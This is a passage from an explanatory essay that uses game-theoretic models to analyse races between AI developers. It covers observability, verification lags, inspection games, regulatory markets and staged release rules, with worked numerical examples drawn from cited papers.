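In the cases so far, each developer has chosen its speed without seeing what its rival does. Take again the systems that are too widely used to stop, where p1 is 0.6 and p2 is 0.1. After expected fines, developer A earns these amounts:

| | B is slow | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is slow** | 10 | 5 |
| **A is fast** | 7 | 7 |

If the developers choose at the same time, both going slow and both going fast are equilibria. If A chooses first and B sees that choice, B does best by matching it, so A gets 10 by going slow and 7 by going fast. A therefore goes slow, B follows, and the fast equilibrium disappears. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, *backward induction*. A doesn't have to commit to staying slow, because speeding up once B is slow would lower A's payoff by 3.

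Visibility can also outweigh risk dominance. Under the law that applies to everyone, going fast is the safer choice for a developer that knows nothing about its rival, even though two fast developers earn only 3 each. But a developer that moves first in full view of its rival goes slow, because it can expect to earn 10 instead of 3.

But visibility can also encourage speed. When the government is more likely to fine two fast developers than one, the first to move goes fast and the other holds back. Each therefore has a reason to launch early and make sure its rival knows.

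### Reports that might be wrong

Developers often have to infer what a rival is doing from leaks, hiring and published test results, and they can get it wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors can eliminate the advantage of moving first. In the running example, such errors bring back the fast equilibrium. Suppose B gets a report of A's choice that is right 95 per cent of the time, and B is already certain that A will go fast. If the report shows that A went slow, B assumes the report is wrong and goes fast anyway. A expects this, so it goes fast and gets 7 instead of the 5 it would get from going slow.

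That argument works only if B is almost certain in advance that A will not go slow. B does better by going slow whenever it puts the chance that A is slow above 40 per cent. If B gave A a 4 per cent chance of going slow beforehand, a report that A is slow would raise that to 44 per cent, and B would go slow too. A would then earn 9.75 on average by going slow. If the report were right only 70 per cent of the time, B would need to give A about a 22 per cent chance beforehand for the report to persuade it to go slow.

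Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim holds only for equilibria in which no player randomises. If players can randomise, his game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, provided observation errors are small. In a laboratory test reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts. Small errors therefore probably threaten caution less than late news or distrust does.

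### Slow news and stubborn rivals

Suppose both developers are already fast, and profits build up evenly over some period. A slows down at the start, but B notices and follows only after a fraction *d* of the period. A earns at a rate of 5 until then and 10 afterward, for an average of 10 − 5*d*. If *d* is below 0.6, this is more than the 7 A would earn by staying fast.

A may also doubt that B will follow at all. If A thinks B will follow with probability *q* and otherwise stay fast, A can expect 5 + 5*q*(1 − *d*) from slowing down. That is more than 7 when

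*q*(1 − *d*) > 0.4.

If A is sure that B will follow, A can slow down first even if B takes up to 60 per cent of the period to notice. If A thinks B is as likely to follow as not, B has to notice within the first 20 per cent. If A puts the probability below 0.4, A won't slow down first even if B would notice immediately.

Each developer would also prefer the other to slow down first. The first to slow down earns at a rate of 5 until its rival learns of it, while the rival keeps earning at 7. Both might therefore stay fast for a while even though both want to slow down.

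### Why firms that see each other stop in time

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard.

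In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed, and each decides when to stop permanently. A firm that has stopped keeps earning profits from what it has built, but these shrink if its rival continues. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The probability of disaster per unit of time, called the *hazard*, depends on the more advanced firm's technology.

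One way to see how far the race can go is to consider a firm that is level with its rival and assumes the rival's technology will not advance. This firm continues as long as its own progress increases its profit at a faster rate than the hazard. The two rates become equal at the *frozen-rival ceiling*. The assumption is too optimistic, since an active rival would keep advancing and take some of the profit. A firm that would stop even on this assumption therefore has little reason to continue alone.

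If the firms can see each other stop, no equilibrium takes them past the ceiling:

1. If one firm has already stopped, the other really does have a frozen rival, so it stops when it reaches the ceiling at the latest.
2. If both are still active at the ceiling, each knows that its rival would see it stop and would then stop too, by step 1.
3. Stopping at the ceiling therefore makes a firm safe, with its rival no further ahead. Continuing is worth at most what it would be worth against a frozen rival, which is less. So the firm stops.

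The same argument works for more than two firms, since each can count on others to stop in turn after it does. The technology also always advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had made no progress.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's share of a prize grows with its lead. The prize grows at a rate of 0.3 with the firm's own technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. When the firms are level, a firm's progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.8, counting both the larger prize and the larger share. The ceiling is at a technology level of about 3.5, and the lower limit is at about 1.9. Without competition for shares, with each firm always getting half the prize, both limits would be at 1.0.

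### When news of a stop comes late

Now suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh write ω for the speed of detection, so the average delay is 1/ω. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

They work through a case in which the danger is so great that both firms would like to stop immediately. The hazard is λ = 1, so disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the race continues. The discount rate is *r* = 0.1. A firm's profit grows at a rate of α = 0.5 with its own technology and falls at a rate of β = 0.25 with its rival's. For each unit of current profit, the possible courses are worth this much to a firm:

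| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop immediately | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never finds out | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first gets something between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival finds out. Stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing when

ω = *r*α/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 here, an average delay of 15 units of time. If news takes longer than that, racing forever is an equilibrium and disaster is certain. Stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so slow news gives the firms two possible outcomes where perfect sight gave them one.

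A delay 15 times as long as the expected wait for disaster is an easy standard to meet. The delay is so long because safety is worth far more than the race in this example, and even a small chance that the rival finds out in time makes stopping worthwhile. The standard is stricter when firms are less patient and there is less danger. If *r* is 0.3 and λ is 0.6, racing forever becomes an equilibrium at an average delay of 2.3 units of time, compared with an expected wait for disaster of 1.7.

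With faster news, the firms eventually stop, but they can overshoot the ceiling. As in the running example, each wants its rival to stop first, which economists call a *war of attrition*. Suppose the average delay is 0.1 in the original example. A firm then gains an extra 0.63 by stopping second instead of first, but each firm loses 7.5 for every unit of time in which both keep racing. Less than a tenth of a unit of joint racing is therefore enough to cancel that gain. When news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most of the order of 1/ω, so it shrinks roughly in line with the delay, and monitoring can be useful in this kind of race without being instant.

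### Why faster news can make things worse

So far, each firm has been sure that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each thinks its rival is rational only with probability *p*, and will otherwise never stop. Rational firms can then coordinate by *going first*, where one stops in the hope that the other follows, or by *stopping together* at a moment when each expects the other to stop. A shared public pledge could perhaps set that moment, if the firms believed it.

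Suppose news takes two units of time on average to arrive. Going first is then worth 3.24 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if it isn't, while racing is worth 1.18. Going first is therefore better than racing when *p*, the probability that the rival is rational, is above 17 per cent.

Stopping together requires less trust, but it creates a new temptation for a firm to keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If the rival is rational, a firm that waits gets 5.45 instead of 10, because it risks disaster in the meantime. If the rival never stops, waiting gets the firm 1.18 instead of 0.74, because it hasn't stopped alone. Stopping together is therefore worthwhile when 4.55*p* is at least 0.44(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rival is rational. This holds when *p* is above about 9 per cent.

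This gives three zones of trust:

- When *p* is below 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- When *p* is between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms can either stop immediately or race forever, and both are equilibria.
- When *p* is above 17 per cent, racing forever is no longer a certainty in any equilibrium. At a *p* of 50 per cent, for example, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4 per cent.

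Faster news makes going first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting for confirmation cheaper, so stopping together becomes harder to sustain. A pair of firms that could only just manage to stop together may lose that option before the news is fast enough for either to go first. When each firm thinks its rival has an 8.3 per cent chance of being rational, this happens:

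| Average delay before news of a stop | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Rational firms stop immediately, or everyone races forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Everyone races forever |
| Less than 0.56 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

A regulator that cut the delay from 3 to 1 would make a previously avoidable disaster certain. The guarantee is still weak when the delay first falls below 0.56. Even at a delay of 0.2, the chance that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 50 per cent.

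A developer that sees only an 8.3 per cent chance of facing a rational rival is extremely distrustful, and in this example the problem arises only between about 7 and 12 per cent. But with *r* at 0.3 and λ at 0.6, by the same formulas it arises between 57 and 70 per cent, a level of trust that competing companies could easily have.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter on AI research, concludes that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their development, as well as tools to verify both that information and the slowdown itself. He compares this with nuclear arms control. His conclusion holds in the model when trust is high. When trust is lower, a modest improvement in verification could be worse than no improvement, and the companies would need either a large improvement or more trust in each other first.

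### Keeping pace with safety

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again. This assumption may be reasonable for a company that disbands its research teams, but a company that only delays its next training run can resume within weeks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the two-firm model from earlier, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and speed up again at any time.

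As before, the safety level is the level of capability that safety knowledge can handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, and the firms' top speed is 1. The parameters α and β measure how a firm's own progress and its rival's affect its profit. The hazard begins when the leading firm passes the safety level and lasts until the safety level catches up, even if both firms have paused.

The hazard may increase as capability moves further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety level worth as much to the firms as the actual, changing hazard does. A race is then worth 1/(*r* − α + β + effective hazard) per unit of current profit, and keeping pace with safety forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

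The two cutoffs come from different comparisons. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5.

- If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, both profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the danger and only racing is an equilibrium.
- If a leading firm slows to the pace of safety while its rival races regardless, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α = 1. The rival's progress hurts it either way, so β drops out. When the effective hazard is above 1, slowing down is worthwhile even against such a rival, and the equilibrium in which both always race disappears.

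Both equilibria exist at an effective hazard of 0.9. Keeping pace is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345, but a firm can't get the 0.4 by slowing down alone.

Firms that expect each other to be cautious will be cautious themselves only if they haven't already gone too far past the safety level. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever firms are past that level, two tied firms will pause to let safety catch up only if this takes less than about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and too much danger. Restraint that would have been an equilibrium at the start of a race may therefore be impossible later, even though the firms themselves haven't changed.

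Faster progress in safety makes caution easier. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so the racing equilibrium disappears. A government could presumably achieve this by funding safety research, without regulating anyone. The result depends on the hazard jumping to 0.9 as soon as capability passes the safety level. If the hazard instead rises gradually from zero, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, and racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to the firms' top speed.

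### Progress that rivals cannot see

A developer can usually see a rival's released products, but not the models the rival is still working on. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag *L*. A firm that is supposed to keep pace with safety can then race for a time *L* before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and the rival can respond by racing but can't undo the lead.

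With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of secretly starting to race is

*B*(*L*) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)*e*^(−2.4*L*).

With no lag, *B*(*L*) equals 1/2.9, or 0.345, the value of an open race. With a very long lag, it approaches 1/2.4, or 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that never notices. Keeping pace is worth 0.4, and *B*(*L*) equals this when *e*^(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, so *L* is about 0.61. If the lag is any longer, each firm gains by cheating, so the cautious equilibrium breaks down.

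Fudenberg and Koh give no figure for this case. The 0.61 comes from applying their formula to a constant hazard, as do the other finite lags here:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which firms can keep pace with safety |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Secrecy is most harmful when the danger is moderate. Firms facing a hazard of 0.6 can agree to be cautious only if they learn of each other's progress almost immediately, while firms facing a hazard of 1 don't need to know about it at all.

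These lags don't translate into months, because one unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to multiply its own profit by about seven if its rival stands still. A discount rate of 3 per unit is also steep. For a firm that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, each unit would be 30 years long.

The lag before rivals learn of a new model has varied a good deal. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Redwood Research thinks companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition. If so, one benefit of competition is that rivals find out sooner. But training and testing take time, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*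 says the major models spend months in internal use before release.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator working inside the company. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, already does a version of this. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such an evaluator might also report to a government, but it would shorten the lag in this model only if it informed rivals quickly.

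Shortening the lag also doesn't remove the fast outcome, in which both firms race. That remains an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm that already expects its rival to race learns nothing useful from seeing it race. Transparency of this kind makes caution possible, but each firm still has to expect the other to be cautious.

### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing. Learning how capable a rival is can have a different effect. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race to build the first powerful AI could become more dangerous when teams knew each other's capabilities. They assumed that the team with the best combination of skill and speed always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and find that the danger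 from teams knowing each other's capabilities depends on it.

They study two countries that, like the teams in the earlier model, have randomly drawn capabilities and can give up safety for a better chance of winning. But now luck also plays a part. If a country's capability minus its safety level is *k*, and its rival's is *k*′, the country wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*) / (*e*^(*mk*) + *e*^(*mk*′)).

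The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, every country is equally likely to win the race. As *m* grows, the leading country's chance of winning approaches 100%.

Public knowledge lets countries that are far apart relax, because cutting corners would change little, but it leads countries that are close to cut their precautions drastically, since a small advantage could settle the race. In one example with strong enmity between the countries, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a country a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it a 95 per cent chance.

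As *m* falls from a high value, two closely matched countries have less to gain from cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak countries that gamble, and they change their behaviour more slowly. The safest case is one in which countries don't even know their own capability, since none can tell whether cutting corners would help. This case is always at least as safe as the one with private knowledge, but AI developers are unlikely to be in it because they constantly test their own models.

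Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the Cold War. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, revealing that it was slightly ahead in a close race. The United States gave its own delayed project new priority and launched a satellite about four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without demonstrating it, hoping that the United States would give up. American planners, who privately believed they were far behind, built up quickly instead. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and it isn't easy to separate the effect of information from everything else that divided the two countries.

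It is uncertain how decisive a lead in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into progress. Much of recent AI development fits that description, which points towards the case where public rankings of capability are dangerous. But several companies can sell AI systems at once, so a small lead may win less than it does in this model.

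The model has only one symmetric equilibrium in each of its three information cases, so information changes how dangerous that equilibrium is but doesn't help countries move between a fast equilibrium and a slow one. The result still matters for designing transparency schemes. An evaluator might be able to confirm that two companies are keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how close their best AI systems are to each other. Rivals would then get the information that supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but not the information that can set off a sprint in this model.

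### Adding a government that responds

None of these models includes a government that reacts to what developers do. In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, racing and caution can both be equilibria because a disaster would ruin both firms and neither can prevent it by slowing down alone. In the running example, a law that applied to every developer as soon as one went fast produced two equilibria for much the same reason. A permanent ban on the industry could replace the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's equations if the ban became more likely as the leading system grew more capable. But the government would then be reacting automatically, without weighing the drawbacks of a ban or considering how many developers were going fast.

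Shared danger and weak enforcement are separate sources of multiple equilibria. If developers became convinced that disaster was very unlikely, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would have only the racing equilibrium. The running example would still have two equilibria, as long as p1 stayed above 0.3 and p2 stayed below it.

A government also changes how much the developers need to see of one another. In the running example, a developer slows down first when *q*(1 − *d*), the chance that its rival will follow multiplied by the share of the period left when the rival notices, is large enough. The threshold is (3 − 10 × p2)/5, so raising p2 from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts it from 0.4 to 0.2. A developer that thinks its rival has an even chance of following can then slow down first if the rival will notice within the first 60 per cent of the period, instead of the first 20 per cent. If developers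 can see each other, raising p2 may therefore end a fast equilibrium before p2 passes 0.3, the level it must pass when they can't, because a higher p2 reduces what a developer gives up by slowing down first.

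## What the government can see and what its actions reveal

A government that wants to raise p2, the chance of a fine when both developers are fast, might begin by improving its inspections. For systems too widely used to stop, we assumed that the government detects fast deployment 60% of the time. We now let this detection rate, *d*, vary. The government still chooses its response after seeing what the developers have done. It fines a lone fast developer whenever it detects one, so p1 = *d*. When it detects two fast developers, it fines them only one time in six, so p2 = *d*/6.

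| Detection rate | Gain from going fast if rival is slow | Gain from going fast if rival is fast | Equilibria | Chance of a fast rival needed to go fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.67 | Fast only | None |
| 0.4 | −1 | 2.33 | Fast and slow | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | −3 | 2 | Fast and slow | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | −5 | 1.67 | Fast and slow | 0.75 |
| 1 | −7 | 1.33 | Fast and slow | 0.84 |

Below a detection rate of 0.3, only the fast equilibrium exists. Above 0.3 there is also a slow equilibrium, which is risk dominant from about 0.51. Better detection therefore helps considerably to keep a slow industry slow. But it never removes the fast equilibrium, because even if the government detects every case, a developer with a fast rival gains 1.33 by going fast too.

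The obstacle is the government's unwillingness to act against every offender it detects. p2 is the detection rate multiplied by the chance that the government acts on what it detects. If that chance is one in six, the detection rate would have to be 1.8 to bring p2 up to 0.3, but a rate can't exceed 1. At a detection rate of 0.6, the government would have to act on more than half of the cases it detects. The same inspections would achieve more under a binding rule to fine every offender, if developers believed the government would follow it.

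The White House accord of September 2026 is an extreme case of observation without consequences, because, as Gan points out, it sets no penalties.

### Seeing in time, and seeing the harm

Earlier detection can raise p2, the probability that the government fines two fast developers, above 0.3 when a higher detection rate alone could not. Suppose the government always fines them if it catches them before hospitals and banks depend on their systems, but only one time in six if it catches them later. With a detection rate of 0.6, p2 exceeds 0.3 if more than 40 per cent of detections come early. With perfect detection, that threshold falls to 16 per cent. An agency with a limited budget might therefore do better to inspect sooner than to inspect more thoroughly.

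The government may also be reluctant to act because it doesn't know how much harm the systems do. Suppose that stopping both would deprive the public of services worth 6, and that the systems do harm worth 12 one time in six and none otherwise. If the government can't measure the harm, it compares the 6 with an average harm of 2 and never acts, so p2 is zero. If it can, it acts only when the harm is 12, so p2 is one in six. Measurement can't raise p2 further, because in the other five cases out of six the government learns that the systems do no harm and should be left alone.

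A single detection rate is a simplification. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a set of tests as a function that gives a detection rate for each level of danger. An agency could be good at finding moderately dangerous systems and poor at finding the most dangerous ones, or the reverse, and an average would not show this.

### Who would pay to inspect a slow industry?

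The analysis so far has assumed that detection is free. Game theorists study costly detection with the *inspection game*, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out for one inspector and one possible offender. Suppose a developer gains 3 by going fast but pays 10 if the agency inspects it. An inspection costs the agency 27, and catching an offender is worth 100 to it. The agency would not inspect a developer that was sure to go slow, but without inspections the developer would go fast. The agency would then inspect, and the developer would slow down again.

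In the only equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random. The agency inspects 30 per cent of the time, which leaves the developer indifferent between the two speeds. The developer goes fast 27 per cent of the time, which leaves the agency indifferent about inspecting. Each side's frequency depends only on the other's payoffs, so doubling the fine to 20 would halve inspections to 15 per cent without changing how often the developer goes fast.

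With two developers and a reluctant government, costly inspection again allows two equilibria. Suppose one inspection covers both developers, the detection rate is 0.6, and the agency still acts against two fast developers only one time in six. Each fine is worth 100 to the agency.

- If both developers are fast, an inspection produces 0.2 fines on average, worth 20. That is less than the 27 it costs, so the agency doesn't inspect, and both developers stay fast.
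- In the other equilibrium, each developer goes fast 30 per cent of the time and the agency inspects two times in three. The average chance of a fine for a fast developer is then exactly 0.3.

The equilibrium in which both developers are reliably slow no longer exists, because an agency with nobody to catch would stop inspecting. The mixed equilibrium is fragile because if developers speed up a little, speed becomes more attractive to each of them before the agency can react, so small disturbances tend to grow.

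The inspection needed can also increase over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development and pay to monitor each other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarted would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. In the main example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Even when the countries can afford the monitoring, it remains an equilibrium for both to race.

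These dates depend on assumed national payoffs and an assumed path of technology, so they aren't forecasts. But the mechanism should also apply to a domestic agency. A budget large enough to catch a hidden training run in time this year may be too small next year.

### Paying regulators to stay alert

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) is an early attempt to model this problem for AI. It considers *regulatory markets*, in which a government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a licensed private regulator to check that it meets them. High-quality regulators bear an extra cost of 1 and have a detection rate of 0.6 in the main examples, while low-quality regulators have a detection rate of zero. Companies see which kind they have hired before deciding whether to develop safely.

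The companies compete in a race model from an earlier study by Han and colleagues. At intermediate levels of risk, safe and unsafe development can both be equilibria, and imitation leads companies to the risk-dominant one. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Without detection, a safe company almost never beats an unsafe rival, but with a detection rate of 0.6 it wins 40 per cent of the time.

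This can change the outcome. When the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, companies act unsafely under a low-quality regulator but safely under a high-quality one. Better detection has more effect here than in the running example because these regulators never hold back when every company is unsafe, and because slowing the offender gives the safe company a chance to win, much as a recall does.

Getting regulators to choose high quality is harder. A government might pay regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch, which looks efficient because it pays only for results. Bova and colleagues compare this with "vigilant" pay, where every regulator receives 1.2 but loses it if the government finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns when companies are safe only under a high-quality regulator.

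| | Bounty | Vigilant pay |
|---|---|---|
| **High-quality regulator** | −1 | 0.2 |
| **Low-quality regulator** | 0 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a high-quality regulator deters the offences it would be paid for catching, so regulators stop investing in quality and companies return to unsafe development. The bounty would work even worse if low-quality regulators could catch a few offenders, because only they would have offenders to catch. Vigilant pay rewards deterrence, so high quality is worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1.

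Vigilant pay doesn't keep every regulator alert. If companies get used to being safe regardless of who inspects them, a low-quality regulator keeps the full 1.2, while a high-quality one keeps only 0.2. Regulators then grow complacent, and unsafe development can return. In the simulations, many, but not all, regulators invest in high quality where it would deter unsafe development.

Vigilant pay also depends on the government discovering what the private regulators missed. The government therefore has to be able to inspect advanced AI itself, at least occasionally, an ability it lacked to begin with. Bova and colleagues accept this and describe private regulators as a complement to government monitoring.

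They find that a government regulator with the same detection rate would deter more unsafe development, but would also slow companies down where the risk is too low to justify it. Private regulators cause less of this unnecessary delay because they stop investing in detection when it wouldn't change what companies do. That advantage shrinks when AI systems harm outsiders. If the harm that companies don't bear reaches 20 per cent of the benefit of getting the technology early, excessive caution is a much smaller concern.

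### When developers and the government disagree about harm

A government may see exactly what a developer is doing without knowing what the developer believes about the danger. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a regulator and a single developer who honestly disagree about how much harm a new system will do. The developer is more optimistic, and only it knows by how much.

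A hypothetical case shows why taxes and liability work badly here. Suppose the regulator thinks a system is equally likely to benefit society by 4 per user or to harm it by 12 per user. Its expected value is −4 per user, so the regulator wouldn't release it to everyone. But a limited test might show which kind of system it is. Suppose a test on a share *m* of the population gives a clear answer with probability √*m*, and that the periods before and after the test count equally. The expected harm from the test is 4*m*. The expected benefit is 2√*m*, because half of the clear answers reveal a system worth 4 per user, which the regulator can then release to everyone. The benefit exceeds the harm by the most when *m* is 6.25 per cent.

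Suppose the law makes the developer pay for all the harm that occurs. A developer that thinks its system has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful would test it on 25 per cent of the population, four times as many people as the regulator would. A developer that puts the chance below 25 per cent would release it to everyone at once. Liability fails because the developer doesn't expect to pay.

If the regulator knew each developer's beliefs, it could correct for this with a tax set in advance that is higher for more optimistic developers. But every developer would then have a reason to claim to be pessimistic.

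Guerreiro and colleagues show that a rule with two stages does better:

1. The regulator either allows full release or, if the expected harm is too great, limits the developer to a test of a certain size. In the example, the limit is 6.25 per cent of the population.
2. After the test, the regulator approves full release if the expected benefit now exceeds the expected harm. Otherwise, the developer must withdraw the system.

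The regulator can work out both steps from its own beliefs. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to sell to at least as many people as the limit allows, so all such developers sell exactly up to the limit, however optimistic they are. The argument would fail for a developer more worried than the regulator. Such a developer might run a smaller test than the regulator wanted, and an upper limit can't force it to run a larger one.

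If a developer can't withdraw a system after release, for example because it has published the model's weights for anyone to copy, the regulator has no second decision to make. The best rule is then to allow a release if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.

A regulator may know even less than this. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume that it doesn't know what the developer might learn or how quickly. They find that the rule that does best in the worst case is again a firm limit, with no extra tax on development below it. A steady tax can fail badly because each month without a disaster may leave the developer just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. The regulator can raise the limit later, but only in response to what it has learned itself.

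Neither model includes competing developers, so they can't be used to tell whether the rule would end a race. But limited testing addresses the reason for the fast equilibrium in the running example. If neither developer's system has spread beyond a small group of users, the government can withdraw both without closing a hospital. It would then act whenever it detected fast deployment, and p2 would rise from *d*/6 to *d*. At a detection rate of 0.6, the fast equilibrium would disappear. The government would still have to notice when a developer exceeded the limit.

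### What developers learn from a missed audit

Developers also learn about the government by watching what it does. An agency that does nothing may be satisfied with what it sees, or it may be unable to act. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector is working normally or permanently lacks capacity.

Suppose a working inspector trying its hardest audits in 50 per cent of periods, and a constrained one in 10 per cent. The firm initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its inspector is constrained, so it expects an audit with a probability of 42 per cent. A period without an audit is 1.8 times as likely with a constrained inspector as with a working one (90 per cent against 50 per cent), so each such period raises the firm's estimate of the chance that its inspector is constrained.

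| Missed audits in a row | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 59% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.17 |

If every audit of a fast developer led to a fine of 10, a developer with a slow rival would go fast after the third missed audit, when the chance it expects of being audited drops below 0.3. Even a working inspector misses three audits in a row one time in eight, so a slow equilibrium could end by chance.

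Lukyanov calls the result a capacity trap. After a long enough run of missed audits, every firm willing to break the rules does so, even though a working inspector is by then trying as hard as it can. Extra effort doesn't help until it produces an audit the firm can see. One completed audit after three misses would raise the expected chance from 0.26 to about 0.41, even if the inspector found nothing wrong.

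An agency that announces only its fines therefore loses some deterrent effect, because audits that find nothing also show that it is working. In the model, steady capacity is also better than occasional bursts. If two agencies start with the same average audit rate, developers' expectations fall less during a quiet period under the agency whose lowest audit rate is higher.

### When intervention reveals weakness

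Developers can learn as much from government action as from inaction. In the running example with a detection rate of 0.6, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be fast or slow loses 0.5 on average by going fast. Suppose the government issues an urgent public warning against hasty releases. The developer may conclude that officials have seen signs of a rush and raise its estimate of a fast rival to 70 per cent. It then gains 0.5 on average by going fast, so a warning meant to slow the industry leads this developer to speed up.

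*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) provides the general theory. Its motivating example is speculators attacking a currency that a central bank is defending, but the players could also be many AI companies deciding whether to defy a licensing rule. Let θ be the government's strength. Keeping the rule is worth θ to the government minus the share of companies that defy it, so the government gives up the rule if that share exceeds θ. The government knows θ, while each company has only a slightly inaccurate estimate. A company that defies the rule gains 0.8 if the rule falls and loses 0.2 if it survives.

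If the government could not act beforehand, the theory of global games implies that there would be one equilibrium, in which the rule would fall whenever θ was below 0.8. Now suppose the government can first take a public step that makes defiance more costly, such as an enforcement campaign, and that this step costs the government 0.3.

- In one equilibrium, companies pay no attention to the step. The government therefore never takes it, and the rule still falls whenever θ is below 0.8.
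- In another, companies comply when they see the step. A government with θ below 0.3 doesn't take it, because the rule is worth less to it than the step costs. A strong government doesn't need to, because few companies would defy it anyway. If companies' estimates are typically wrong by 0.05, only governments with θ between 0.3 and about 0.4 take the step, and the rule survives whenever θ is at least 0.3.

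With a θ of 0.35, running the campaign saves the government's rule in the second equilibrium but would be useless in the first. With a θ of 0.5, the rule falls in the first equilibrium and survives in the second, although the government does nothing in either. Angeletos and colleagues call this a *policy trap*, because what the government can achieve, and what it can sensibly try, depends on how companies expect to interpret its actions. Each size of step that companies might find convincing gives a different equilibrium of the second kind.

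The step creates these equilibria because every company can infer from it that the government is neither very weak nor very strong, and companies can coordinate on different responses. If the government had to choose its step before it knew its own strength, there would again be a single equilibrium. Several equilibria remain even if each company sees the step with its own small error.

Some predictions hold even with multiple equilibria. In *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan's work, the policy is more likely to fail when underlying conditions are weaker, and the policymaker takes the costly step only in a small range of moderate conditions. This range shrinks as the players' information improves. In the example, halving the companies' errors would narrow it to between 0.3 and 0.35.

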